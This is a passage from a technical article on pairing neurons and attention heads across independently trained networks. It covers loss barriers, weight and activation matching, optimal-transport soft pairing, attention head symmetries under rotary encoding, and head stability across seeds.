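The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary, as it was for GPT-2, but the trend is too large to come from the threshold alone. The paper also describes conv5 as one of the two best-matched layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% figure. Even so, one-to-one matching describes the first layer of these networks fairly well and the fourth layer badly.

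### The loss barrier

Much of the later work on pairing had a different aim, which was to merge two trained networks by averaging their weights. Averaging makes sense only if the neurons in the same position do similar things. Otherwise it blends, say, an edge detector with a colour detector and ruins both. Researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier. Let θ_A and θ_B be all the weights of the two networks and 𝓛 the loss, the error that training reduces. The barrier is

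$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big)$$

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from the first network to the second. If the losses at the two ends are 0.20 and 0.24, which average 0.22, and the highest loss along the line is 1.10, the barrier is 1.10 − 0.22 = 0.88. Reordering B's neurons doesn't change what B computes, but it moves θ_B and so changes the line. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) looked for reorderings that remove the barrier, in support of an earlier conjecture that ordinary training nearly always leads to solutions with no barrier between them once the neurons are in the right order.

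Git Re-Basin tests three methods. Activation matching solves one assignment problem per layer, scoring pairs of neurons by their activations in the two networks on the same data. Each layer can be matched separately because the order of its neurons doesn't affect the activations in the next layer. Weight matching uses no data. The third method trains the reordering directly to lower the loss of the averaged network. It gave the best results by a fairly small margin, but needed by far the most computation.

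### Why weight matching couples the layers

Comparing weights requires the neighbouring layers to be in matching order, and those layers have the same problem. Weight matching therefore looks for reorderings of all hidden layers that together bring B's weights as close as possible to A's:

$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\langle W_\ell^{A},\;P_\ell\,W_\ell^{B}\,P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right\rangle$$

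Here W_ℓ is the weight matrix into layer ℓ, P_ℓ is the matrix that reorders B's neurons in that layer, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding up the products. The network's inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so P₀ and P_L leave the order unchanged. Every other P_ℓ appears once with the layer's incoming weights and once with its outgoing ones. With one hidden layer, finding the best reordering is an ordinary assignment problem. With two or more, Ainsworth and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

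They approximate the solution by alternating between layers. The procedure starts with B's neurons in their original order and visits the hidden layers in random order. At each layer it holds the others fixed, which leaves an assignment problem with the score table

$$C_\ell=W_\ell^{A}P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^{B})^{\top}+(W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^{B}$$

The first term compares incoming weights and the second compares outgoing weights, both under the current order of units in the neighbouring layers. The procedure solves this problem exactly, moves to the next layer, and repeats until a full pass changes nothing. It must stop because every change raises the total and there are finitely many orderings.

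An example from the same paper shows why one pass is not enough. Two networks each have one input and two hidden layers of two neurons, and each neuron in the first hidden layer connects only to the neuron with the same number in the second.

| | Input to layer 1 | Layer 1 to layer 2 | Layer 2 to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 1.1 | 1, 0.1 | 1, 0 |
| Network B | 1, 1.1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

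For a positive input x, A computes x and B computes 1.1x. The signal runs through the neurons numbered 1 in A and the neurons numbered 2 in B. The incoming weights are 1 and 1.1 in both first layers, so a single pass from input to output that uses only incoming weights keeps the first layer's order. It also keeps the second layer's order, and the averaged network computes only about 0.55x. The alternating procedure, if it starts at the first layer, also keeps that layer's order at first. It then swaps the second layer's neurons because their outgoing weights match better that way, which raises the total from 2.31 to 3.21. When it returns to the first layer, a swap there now raises the total to 4.20, and the averaged network computes 1.05x.

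Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. The averaged network had an accuracy of 51.01% after full weight matching, but only about 7% when they limited the matching to a single pass.

### How the alternating procedure gets stuck

The procedure stops when no change to a single layer raises the total, though changing two layers at once might still raise it. Suppose A has two hidden layers of two neurons each, with input weights (1, 1.1), connections of 2 and 1 between neurons with the same number, and output weights (1, 1.1). Let B be a copy of A with the neurons swapped in both hidden layers, so that its weights are (1.1, 1), then 1 and 2, then (1.1, 1). The correct match swaps the neurons back in both layers.

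| Layers of B swapped | Total |
|---|---|
| Neither | 8.40 |
| Only the first | 4.41 |
| Only the second | 4.41 |
| Both | 9.42 |

If the procedure starts from "neither", either single swap breaks the agreement between the strong connections in the middle and lowers the total. The procedure therefore stops at a local optimum of 8.40, with every neuron wrongly paired, although B is a perfect copy. Larger networks usually give the procedure more evidence. In a handful of tests, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network at random and recovered the exact shuffle in three or four passes. But independently trained networks offer much noisier evidence than a shuffled copy, and the result can depend on the order in which the procedure visits the layers. Running it several times with different orders is a quick way to check for this, since a run on ResNet-50 took 33 seconds.

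With weight matching, the barrier disappeared between small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and between very wide ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). On ImageNet it fell by 67%. CIFAR-10 networks of normal width still had a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues don't know whether their methods miss good reorderings of narrow networks or whether none exist, since a failed search is consistent with both. Weight matching also failed on networks early in training, and with some designs and learning rates. A low barrier is stronger evidence that the averaged network works well than that any single pair of units is matched correctly.

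All of these methods assume that a unit's counterpart is in the same layer. Ainsworth and colleagues built two small networks by hand that both pick out points whose first coordinate is negative and whose second is positive. One network tests the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and the other does the reverse. Both are perfectly accurate, but no reordering of their units removes the barrier between them. A layer-by-layer pairing cannot match the tests they share, because those tests are at different depths. The example does not show whether ordinary training produces such reversals, and the conjecture about barriers covers only networks from ordinary training.

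### Pairing more than two networks

When several networks are matched two at a time, the pairings can contradict each other. Suppose neuron 5 in network A matches neuron 9 in B, which matches neuron 2 in C, which matches neuron 7 in A. If "matches" means the same thing throughout, at least one of these pairs must be wrong. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that this happens with weight matching. Reordering a network's neurons by each pairing in turn, around a loop of three networks, produced a version far from the original in weight space and in a different low-loss region.

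Crisostomi's remedy is to match every network to one common ordering instead of to each other. The pairing from A to B maps A's units into the common ordering and then from there to B's units, so following the pairings around any loop of networks brings each unit back to itself. The method also improves all layers together in small steps, each blending the current solution with a better one, instead of fixing one layer at a time. This makes it a sensible choice for claims about many seeds, though the pairings can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

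### Soft pairing and unequal widths

One-to-one matching cannot use every neuron when one layer is wider than the other. One option is to let each neuron in the narrower layer take a different partner and leave the surplus unpaired. Another is soft pairing, which can split a neuron between several partners. Its mathematics comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move goods. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, give the picture of warehouses. Each of the N_A neurons in one layer ships an equal share, 1/N_A, of the goods. Each of the N_B neurons in the other must receive 1/N_B. The plan P that gives the highest total similarity solves

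$$\max_{P\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,s(i,j)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_jP_{ij}=\frac1{N_A},\quad \sum_iP_{ij}=\frac1{N_B}$$

When layers have equal width, splitting never improves on the best one-to-one matching, and the result is the average score of the matched pairs. For the table at the start of this section, that is 2.35/3 = 0.78. *Deep Model Merging* (2024), a survey, treats transport as a generalization of the assignment problem. Researchers can also choose more splitting than the optimum requires, and *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a setting that controls this, with lower values producing less splitting.

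Removing A3 from the table leaves two A neurons and three B neurons. Each A neuron now has a share of 1/2 to distribute, and each B neuron must receive 1/3. The best plan sends two thirds of A1's share to B2 and one third to B1, and it sends one third of A2's share to B1 and two thirds to B3. Its score is 0.625. Most of A2's share goes to B3, even though their similarity is only 0.20, because B3 must receive its full 1/3 from somewhere. A large entry in a transport plan therefore doesn't by itself show that two neurons correspond. Pairing each A neuron with one partner and leaving B3 out is a much better guide to individual counterparts. This matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average similarity of 0.825.

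Soft pairing works better for comparing whole layers. Khosla and Williams describe two networks, X and Y, with three neurons each and nothing in common, and a third network, Z, whose six neurons include counterparts for all of them. Under best match, X and Y are both perfectly similar to Z but have a similarity of 0 to each other. Leaving the surplus neurons unpaired gives the same result. Both rules favor wide layers, which are more likely to contain a counterpart for any given neuron. Soft pairing gives Z a similarity of 0.5 to both X and Y.

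Khosla and Williams also used the soft score to test whether individual neurons recur across networks. As they gradually rotated the axes of one image classifier's activations, which turns each neuron into a mixture of neurons, that classifier's score against another fell. This held across seeds, two designs and two training sets. Like the rotation baseline for GPT-2, the result shows that training tends to produce similar individual neurons, not only similar layers.

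*Model Fusion via Optimal Transport* (Singh and Jaggi, 2019) uses transport to merge networks in a single pass from input to output. For two VGG11 image classifiers with accuracies of about 90%, plain averaging gave 17.02% and averaging after transport gave 85.98%. For two ResNet18 classifiers at about 93%, plain averaging gave 18.49% and averaging after transport gave 77.00%. Without further training, neither merged network was as accurate as the two networks it came from. Ainsworth and colleagues' weight matching reached 86.57% on the same VGG11 weights, but on the ImageNet networks it reached 51.01% and transport only 1.38%. The single pass probably explains much of that gap, since weight matching also did badly when limited to one pass.

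Singh and Jaggi could also merge a wide network into a narrower one. Networks of different depths are harder to merge, as *On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (2021) points out, because the method must first decide which layers to compare. The second convolutional layer has 128 channels in VGG11 and 64 in the deeper VGG13, and the two layers work on images of different sizes, so matching layers by position would be a mistake.

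### Progressive alignment

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi proposed a way to make weight matching less likely to get stuck in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (October 2026). They argue that weight matching turns uncertain scores into firm pairs too early. A wrong pair in one layer then distorts the score tables of neighbouring layers, and the error spreads.

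Their method visits the layers from input to output and computes much the same score table C as before. It finds the Hungarian pairing P̂ for that table but doesn't adopt it outright. Instead it uses a blend, controlled by a "temperature" τ:

$$P=\hat P\left[\tau\,(\hat P^{\top}C)^{\langle\tau\rangle}+(1-\tau)I\right]$$

I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The superscript ⟨τ⟩ means raising a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions) to the power τ, so lowering τ makes these factors more equal. At τ = 1 the formula returns the score table C, so the neighbouring layers receive graded scores instead of firm pairs. At τ = 0 it gives the Hungarian pairing. The method uses τ = 1, then 0.5, then 0, and runs ordinary weight matching from the result.

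Both this method and plain weight matching recovered every pair on shuffled copies of single networks, so that test did not show which was better. A harder test used neural radiance fields (NeRFs), small networks that store a 3D scene and render it from any viewpoint. Horioka and colleagues trained two NeRFs from different starts on each of eight scenes, averaged them after matching, and compared the rendered images with the true ones. Scores are in decibels, and higher is better.

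| Method | Needs input data | Image quality at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | No | 6.21 |
| Weight matching | No | 11.07 |
| Progressive alignment | No | 14.40 |
| Activation matching | Yes | 16.22 |

Progressive alignment clearly did better than weight matching. It was also faster, taking about 6 seconds, compared with 154 for ten runs of weight matching. Activation matching, which is older and simpler, did better than both. Horioka and colleagues consider the comparison unequal because activation matching needs camera positions and rays as inputs to the networks. That objection is fair for someone who has only the weights, but a researcher who can run both networks has little reason to give up the extra information.

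The evidence is also limited to one pair of seeds and one type of network, and the result depends on the temperature schedule. Lowering the temperature straight from 1 to 0 gave 12.85, and lowering it in five steps gave 13.45, so a more gradual schedule is not reliably better. All three schedules still beat weight matching, which suggests that delaying the firm pairs helps, even if the choice of three steps was partly lucky.

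### Which method suits which case

A researcher who can run the networks and wants to make a claim about particular neurons would naturally match one layer at a time, using correlation to score the pairs and the Hungarian algorithm to choose among them. The algorithm solves each layer exactly, and errors in one layer can't spread to another. Each neuron's best match is also worth computing. If both rules choose the same partner at a high score, the pair doesn't depend on the rule. If they choose different partners, as for A1 in the example, the researcher should report both candidates.

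Weight matching is suitable when no suitable inputs are available or when the aim is to reorder and average whole networks. It needs several runs with different layer orders, and there is little reason to trust pairs that change between runs. Progressive alignment is worth trying when the barrier remains high after weight matching, though so far only the NeRF experiments support using it on independently trained networks.

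When layers have unequal widths, soft pairing is suitable for comparing whole layers, while a one-to-one matching that leaves some units unpaired is suitable for claims about single units. A minimum score for accepting a pair is useful even when the widths are equal. In *Convergent Learning*, for example, pairing every conv4 channel would have produced mostly poor matches.

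## Matching attention heads

The pairing rules for neurons also work for attention heads, but it is harder to score the similarity of two heads. A neuron outputs one number per token, while a head works with vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, whose coordinates are as arbitrary as the order of neurons in a layer.

### Changes that leave a head's function intact

A head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K convert each token's residual-stream vector into two shorter vectors, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into proportions that add up to 1. These proportions form the head's attention pattern. The value matrix W_V produces the vector that the head carries over from each token, and the output matrix W_O converts the result back into residual-stream coordinates.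 If x_m is the vector of token m, written as a row, the head adds the following to token m (leaving out a constant scaling factor):

$$\sum_n a_{mn}\,x_n\,W_VW_O^{\top},\qquad a_{mn}=\operatorname{softmax}_n\!\left(x_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top}\right)$$

An attention head uses W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. It uses W_V and W_O only through W_VW_Oᵀ, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes. An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads, each with all four of its matrices, doesn't change the layer's output. Neither does a change of basis inside a head. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_QUᵀ and W_K with W_KU⁻¹ leaves the QK matrix unchanged, because U cancels in the product. W_V and W_O can be changed in the same way, using a separate invertible matrix.

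Here is a head with two-dimensional queries and keys, before and after a quarter turn of both:

$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\; W_K=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\; W_Q'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\; W_K'=\begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The QK matrix has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1) in both cases, so the attention pattern is the same for every input. Yet the old and new W_Q have a cosine similarity of 0, as do the old and new W_K, so someone comparing the raw matrices would conclude that the two heads had nothing in common. In a head with 64-dimensional queries, U has 4,096 free entries, so raw matrices from independent runs are close to useless for matching.

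The QK and OV matrices don't have this problem. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) likens such quantities to the observables of a physical theory, which are often fewer than its parameters. But both matrices have a row and a column for each residual-stream coordinate, and those coordinates differ arbitrarily between seeds. Comparing the matrices of two independent runs therefore requires aligning their residual streams first.

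### The equivalence theorem

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that, under mild conditions, no other changes leave an attention layer's function intact. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, restate the theorem for two layers that may have different numbers of heads. It has two conditions:

1. All four matrices of every head have full rank, meaning a rank equal to the head's dimension.
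2. Within each layer, no two heads have the same QK matrix.

If the two layers then give the same output for every input sequence, they have the same number of heads, and some reordering of the heads, with changes of basis inside them, turns one layer's weights into the other's.

Suppose layers A and B compute the same function. If we combine all their heads into one layer and reverse the sign of B's OV matrices, the combined layer outputs zero for every input. The 2024 paper proves that heads with different QK matrices cannot cancel each other, so the OV matrices of the heads that share a QK matrix must sum to zero. By condition 2, at most one head from A and one from B can share any given QK matrix. A head that shared its QK matrix with no other would need an OV matrix of zero, which condition 1 rules out. Each head in A therefore has the same QK matrix as exactly one head in B, and their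 original OV matrices are equal.

So if both conditions hold and B computes exactly the same function as A, their QK and OV matrices determine the only possible pairing of heads. Both conditions hold for all but a negligible set of weights, but trained heads can come close to violating the second, and more than one pairing may fit when QK matrices coincide. Independent training runs almost never produce exactly equal functions, and the theorem doesn't establish how similar the QK and OV matrices must be when the functions are only close.

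### How rotary position encoding shrinks the symmetry

Many current language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score for tokens m and n becomes

$$x_m\,W_Q\,R_{m-n}\,W_K^{\top}\,x_n^{\top}$$

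where R rotates every pair by the angle for the distance m − n. Because R stands between the query and key matrices, U cancels only if it commutes with R at every distance. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives what this allows: U may rotate and scale each pair of coordinates but may not mix different pairs, unless some of them rotate at the same speed. A 64-dimensional head then has 64 free numbers in its queries and keys instead of 4,096. In their 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues prove that no further freedom remains, under conditions like those above. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom. The older sinusoidal encoding only adds a position vector to each token before attention, so it leaves the symmetry as it was.

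Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share a key matrix, reduces the symmetry further (*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, 2026). For a layer of 32 heads of dimension 128, the symmetry of the queries and keys has 32·128² = 524,288 free parameters without RoPE or grouping, but 8·128 = 1,024 with RoPE and 8 groups. A valid matching must also send all the heads in one group to the same group in the other network.

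With RoPE, W_QW_Kᵀ no longer fully determines where a head attends. In the two-dimensional example, suppose we double the first coordinate of the queries and halve the second, and do the reverse to the keys. W_QW_Kᵀ stays the same, but at a distance where RoPE's rotation R turns the pair by 90 degrees, the top-left entry of W_QRW_Kᵀ changes from −2 to −8, so the head attends differently. A full comparison of two heads therefore needs W_QRW_Kᵀ at several distances.

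### Matching in two stages

Tran and colleagues use these results to match the heads of two layers, A and B, without any data. They first pair each head in A with a head in B, then align the coordinates within each pair.

1. Compute every head's QK matrix M and OV matrix N. Subtract from each row of M its own average.
2. Score every pair of heads by the distance between their matrices, where lower is better:

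$$C_{ij}=\lVert \bar M_i^{A}-\bar M_j^{B}\rVert^2+\lVert N_i^{A}-N_j^{B}\rVert^2$$

3. Solve the assignment problem for this table with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. In each matched pair, find the U that brings B's query and key matrices closest to A's. The best rotation has an exact solution, and gradient descent improves on it. With RoPE, the problem splits into a small separate problem for each pair of coordinates.
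5. Do the same for the value and output matrices.

The subtraction in step 1 is meant to remove a part of M that doesn't affect the softmax output. Removing it leaves the output unchanged only if the coordinates of every token vector add up to the same number, as they do after layer normalization but before its learned rescaling.

Someone who only wants to know which heads correspond can stop after step 3. Steps 4 and 5 matter for averaging weights, because the loss barrier can remain high even when every head is matched correctly. Tran and colleagues tested six-layer models with four heads per layer, in which they had retrained only the first attention layer from new random weights. Averaging without the second stage produced a loss barrier 62 to 91% as high as the one between unaligned networks, compared with 7 to 12% when the second stage was included.

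Four heads have only 24 orderings, so the researchers could try them all. When all 24 were ranked by loss barrier, the ordering from step 3 had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7, depending on the data and position encoding. Its barrier exceeded the lowest one by at most about 5% of the gap between the best ordering and unaligned averaging. This is an excellent result for merging, but it is less reassuring for a claim about one particular head, because several orderings evidently average almost equally well. The ranks were about as good with RoPE as without, even though step 2 uses the QK matrix only at distance zero.

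Because the rest of the network was frozen, the two layers in these tests also shared a residual-stream basis. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models, the barrier disappeared only on small datasets. It remained on ImageNet and on three large text collections, where the method did not align the residual stream.

### Other ways to score a pair of heads

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, compare heads by their activations. They record the vector each head produces just before the output matrix, and correlate every coordinate of one head with every coordinate of the other. For each pair of heads, an inner assignment problem finds the one-to-one matching of coordinates with the highest total correlation, and that total is the pair's score. An outer assignment problem then uses these scores to match the heads. They tested this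 on all ten pairs of five BERT language models with different seeds, using 100,000 sentences from books. All the variants below also matched the neurons.

| Treatment of attention | Loss barrier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 4.31 | 0.21 |
| Heads kept in their original order, coordinates matched | 4.13 | 0.20 |
| Coordinates matched across all heads, ignoring head boundaries | 3.97 | 0.25 |
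| Heads matched, then coordinates | 3.71 | 0.23 |

Matching the heads gave the lowest barrier, but it beat ignoring head boundaries by only about one standard error. Average correlations after alignment never exceeded 0.3. These low correlations don't show that the models differ, because the score allows only reorderings of coordinates inside a head, while the true symmetry also allows rotations. Suppose one head is an exact copy of another in a randomly rotated basis, and its 64 coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best one-to-one matching of coordinates would then give an average correlation of only about 0.25.

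Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, compare heads by the singular values (stretching factors) of W_Q, W_K and W_V. They add the three distances for each possible pair of heads, then use the Hungarian algorithm to pair the heads so that the total distance is smallest. Next, they match coordinates within each pair. Keeping these steps separate prevents what they call head contamination, in which a reordered head contains pieces of several original heads.

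Rotations inside the head or of the residual stream don't change singular values, so this score needs no alignment. But it discards the directions, so two heads that attend to entirely different things can have the same singular values. The score also penalizes rescaling that leaves the head unchanged, such as doubling W_Q and halving W_K, because this changes the singular values of both matrices.

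The test was a practical one. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned an image model and transferred the resulting weight changes to a separately pre-trained model of the same design, using the matching to reorder them. The gains in accuracy on the fine-tuned task, in percentage points, were:

| Head matching | EuroSAT (satellite images) | GTSRB (traffic signs) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
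| Singular values | 4.95 | 1.10 | 3.64 |
| Best coordinate match for every pair of heads | 1.32 | 0.60 | 3.39 |
| Original head order | 2.22 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The 2026 comparison by Tran and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They tried five distances in the score table of step 2: the sum of squared differences, the sum of absolute differences, cosine distance, correlation distance and a spectral distance. The first four performed almost identically. Spectral distance often did worse, especially when more of the network had been retrained. With all attention layers retrained on ImageNet, the averaged model's accuracy was 70.7% with squared differences and 39.1% with spectral distance. However, spectral distance was slightly ahead for a single retrained transformer block on ImageNet, and the choice of distance made practically no difference on the text collection WikiText-103.

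These findings are compatible. When networks share much of their residual-stream basis, the directions in the QK and OV matrices are informative, so a score that discards them loses accuracy. Between separately pre-trained models, those directions can't be compared without alignment, and the coordinate-matching alternative that Rinaldi and colleagues tried depends on raw weights. The two spectral measures may also differ in detail. Even if singular values work well for transferring weight changes, that doesn't show that they identify individual heads correctly.

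A better option for independent runs is to align the residual streams and then compare the products. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, find a single rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the weights along B's residual path closest to A's. They apply it to B's QK and OV matrices and solve the assignment problem with the same kind of distance as in step 2, without the subtraction. They also tried "learned matching", which starts from this result and adjusts the alignment to lower the averaged network's loss. The networks were vision transformers (ViTs) for small photographs and small GPT-2-style models, with six layers of eight heads each. The loss barriers were:

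| Method | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching, following Verma and Elbayad | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with a residual rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with a residual rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Activation matching did much worse here than weight matching, the reverse of the NeRF result for neurons. One likely reason is that activation matching only reorders coordinates, whereas the transformer's symmetries also allow rotations. Verma and Elbayad had found that reordering the residual stream raised the barrier from 4.95 to at least 7.34. Learned matching left the head pairings essentially unchanged and mainly refined the rotation. This supports the pairings only mildly, because learned matching started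 from them and may have failed to find better ones.

Aligning the coordinates inside heads is also a useful addition to other merging methods. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) proposes doing this with rotations. This alignment is unnecessary for identifying corresponding heads once one has their QK and OV matrices.

### How stable heads are across seeds

Bali and colleagues avoid the problem of bases by comparing attention patterns. A pattern has a row and a column for each token of the text, so patterns from different runs can be compared directly when the text is the same. However, this comparison ignores the OV matrix, so two heads that attend to the same tokens but produce opposite outputs count as identical.

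The study covers 1,210 networks in 26 configurations of GPT-style models. Twenty-four configurations combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without layers of neurons, and with either Adam or AdamW as the training algorithm. Each of these was trained 50 times, with each run using 2 billion tokens. The other two configurations are 12-layer GPT-2 Small models, one for each algorithm, trained 5 times each with 9 billion tokens per run.

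To score two heads, the researchers flatten their attention patterns on a prompt into lists, take the cosine similarity and average it over 100 prompts. For head i in run m, they keep the best match in the same layer of another run n, then average over all the other runs:

$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\bar s_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

Here s̄ is the average similarity over prompts, and N is the number of runs. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5, and it was higher again in the later layers. The least stable layer was generally near the middle in the 8- and 12-layer models, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

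Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, and most best matches came from a similar depth, with more spread in the middle layers. Restricting the search to one layer can still miss counterparts. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) used a per-head statistic to find the heads involved in one task, in six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model. This selected four heads in layer 0 in one seed and heads in layers 5 to 7 in the other five. But knocking out the same four layer-0 positions in one of those five seeds reduced its task score from 0.526 to 0.251, about as much as knocking out the heads selected in that seed. The location of the strongest signal may therefore vary more across seeds than the location of the heads the task needs. Previous-token attention, by contrast, starts to form around step 1,000 in every Pythia-14M seed that Trott examined.

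### Prompt length, weight decay and the residual stream

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer text. Some of the fall is simple arithmetic, though. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree there, and short patterns have few other places to disagree. Compare a previous-token head with a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of L tokens, their cosine similarity is

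$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1L}{L}}$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although neither head has changed. A shared habit can inflate the score at any length. If two heads both put 90% of their attention on the first token and the remaining 10% on different tokens, their similarity is about 0.99.

Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads clearly more stable across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer models with neurons and in all the attention-only models, while accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. The cause is uncertain. Bali and colleagues suspected that growing weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlations across layers were −0.51 and −0.82 in the two 12-layer models, but only −0.03 in one 8-layer configuration. The correlations of ±1 for two-layer models are uninformative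 because a line always fits two points. Smaller query and key weights also make attention more even, which makes any two heads look more alike. Comparing how similar the heads within each layer are under Adam and AdamW would show how much of the gain comes from this.

The residual stream was consistently more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream's stability with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the similarities and differences among the same inputs, ignoring rotations of the activations. The result is plausible because different sets of heads could add up to similar totals. But CKA and best-match cosine similarity are different scales, so comparing their values gives only rough evidence.

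The researchers also switched off heads one at a time. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, though the correlations were small and noisy. If the pattern is real, a study limited to stable heads would leave out some important ones.

### Why high stability need not mean individual correspondence

Bali and colleagues say that their score "obviates the need for Hungarian matching". They are right that renumbering the heads cannot change the score, but best match can still match several heads to the same head in the other run. Suppose a layer in run A has three identical previous-token heads, while the same layer in run B has one such head and two unrelated ones. Let the similarity be 1.0 between previous-token heads and 0.2 otherwise. If each head in A is matched to its most similar head in B, the layer's stability is 1.0. If each head in B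 is matched to its most similar head in A, the stability is (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47, which is also the average similarity for the best one-to-one matching. A layer can therefore have a stability of 1.0 even when two of its three heads have no counterpart of their own.

One-to-one matching would expose that case, but it would not expose the ambiguity if B also had three previous-token heads. All six possible matchings would then score 1.0, so we couldn't tell from the scores which head corresponds to which.

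The study's results suggest that this matters in practice. The researchers also compared each head with the others in its own layer and found that heads were most alike in the early and late layers, where stability was highest, and most distinct in the middle layers, where it was lowest. The metric would produce this pattern by itself, because a head that resembles its neighbours has more chances of a good match in another run than a distinctive head does. The researchers interpret the pattern as a fact about the networks, which may be partly right, but some of the mid-depth dip in stability could be due to less repetition among the heads rather than lower reproducibility.

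High stability remains good evidence that a kind of attention pattern recurs across seeds. To claim that a particular head recurs, a researcher also needs to know how well the second-best match scored. A layer-5 head whose best match scores 0.70 and whose second-best scores 0.30 has a more clearly identified counterpart than a layer-1 head with scores of 1.00 and 0.99.

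## When repeated units leave the pairing undetermined

If each of two networks contains k identical copies of a unit, all k! ways of pairing the copies have the same total score. When there are several groups of copies, these counts multiply, so a layer with three groups of four has 4!·4!·4! = 13,824 equally good pairings, even if every other unit has one clear partner. The Hungarian algorithm returns only one of them, usually depending on the order in which the units are stored, and its output doesn't show that the other 13,823 have the same score.

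For exact copies in independent runs, there is probably no single right pairing for better evidence to find, because the function a network computes doesn't determine how much each copy contributes.

### Exact copies can trade output weight

Two neurons with the same incoming weights w and the same bias b always have the same activation. Their joint contribution to a neuron in the next layer is

$$a_1\,\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)+a_2\,\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)=(a_1+a_2)\,\sigma(w^{\top}x+b)$$

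so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. The four networks below differ only in how they split a total of 4, and they give the same output for every input.

| Network | Outgoing weights of the twins | Effect of removing twin 1 | Effect of removing twin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | Output falls by 3σ | Output falls by σ |
| B | 2, 2 | Output falls by 2σ | Output falls by 2σ |
| C | 5, −1 | Output falls by 5σ | Output rises by σ |
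| D | 4, 0 | Output falls by 4σ | None |

There is no reason to choose one twin in B over the other as the counterpart of A's twin 1. The table also shows a weakness of knock-out tests, which give different results here for networks that compute the same function. With k copies of a unit, each with m outgoing weights, (k − 1)·m numbers can vary freely without changing the network's function, so four copies that each feed 1,000 neurons leave 3,000 free numbers.

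Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, use this example to show that a network's outputs do not always determine its weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, call two such neurons a clone pair and point out that the argument works for any activation function. In a ReLU network, two neurons also count as copies if one's incoming weights and bias are a positive multiple of the other's.

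### What the uniqueness theorems exclude

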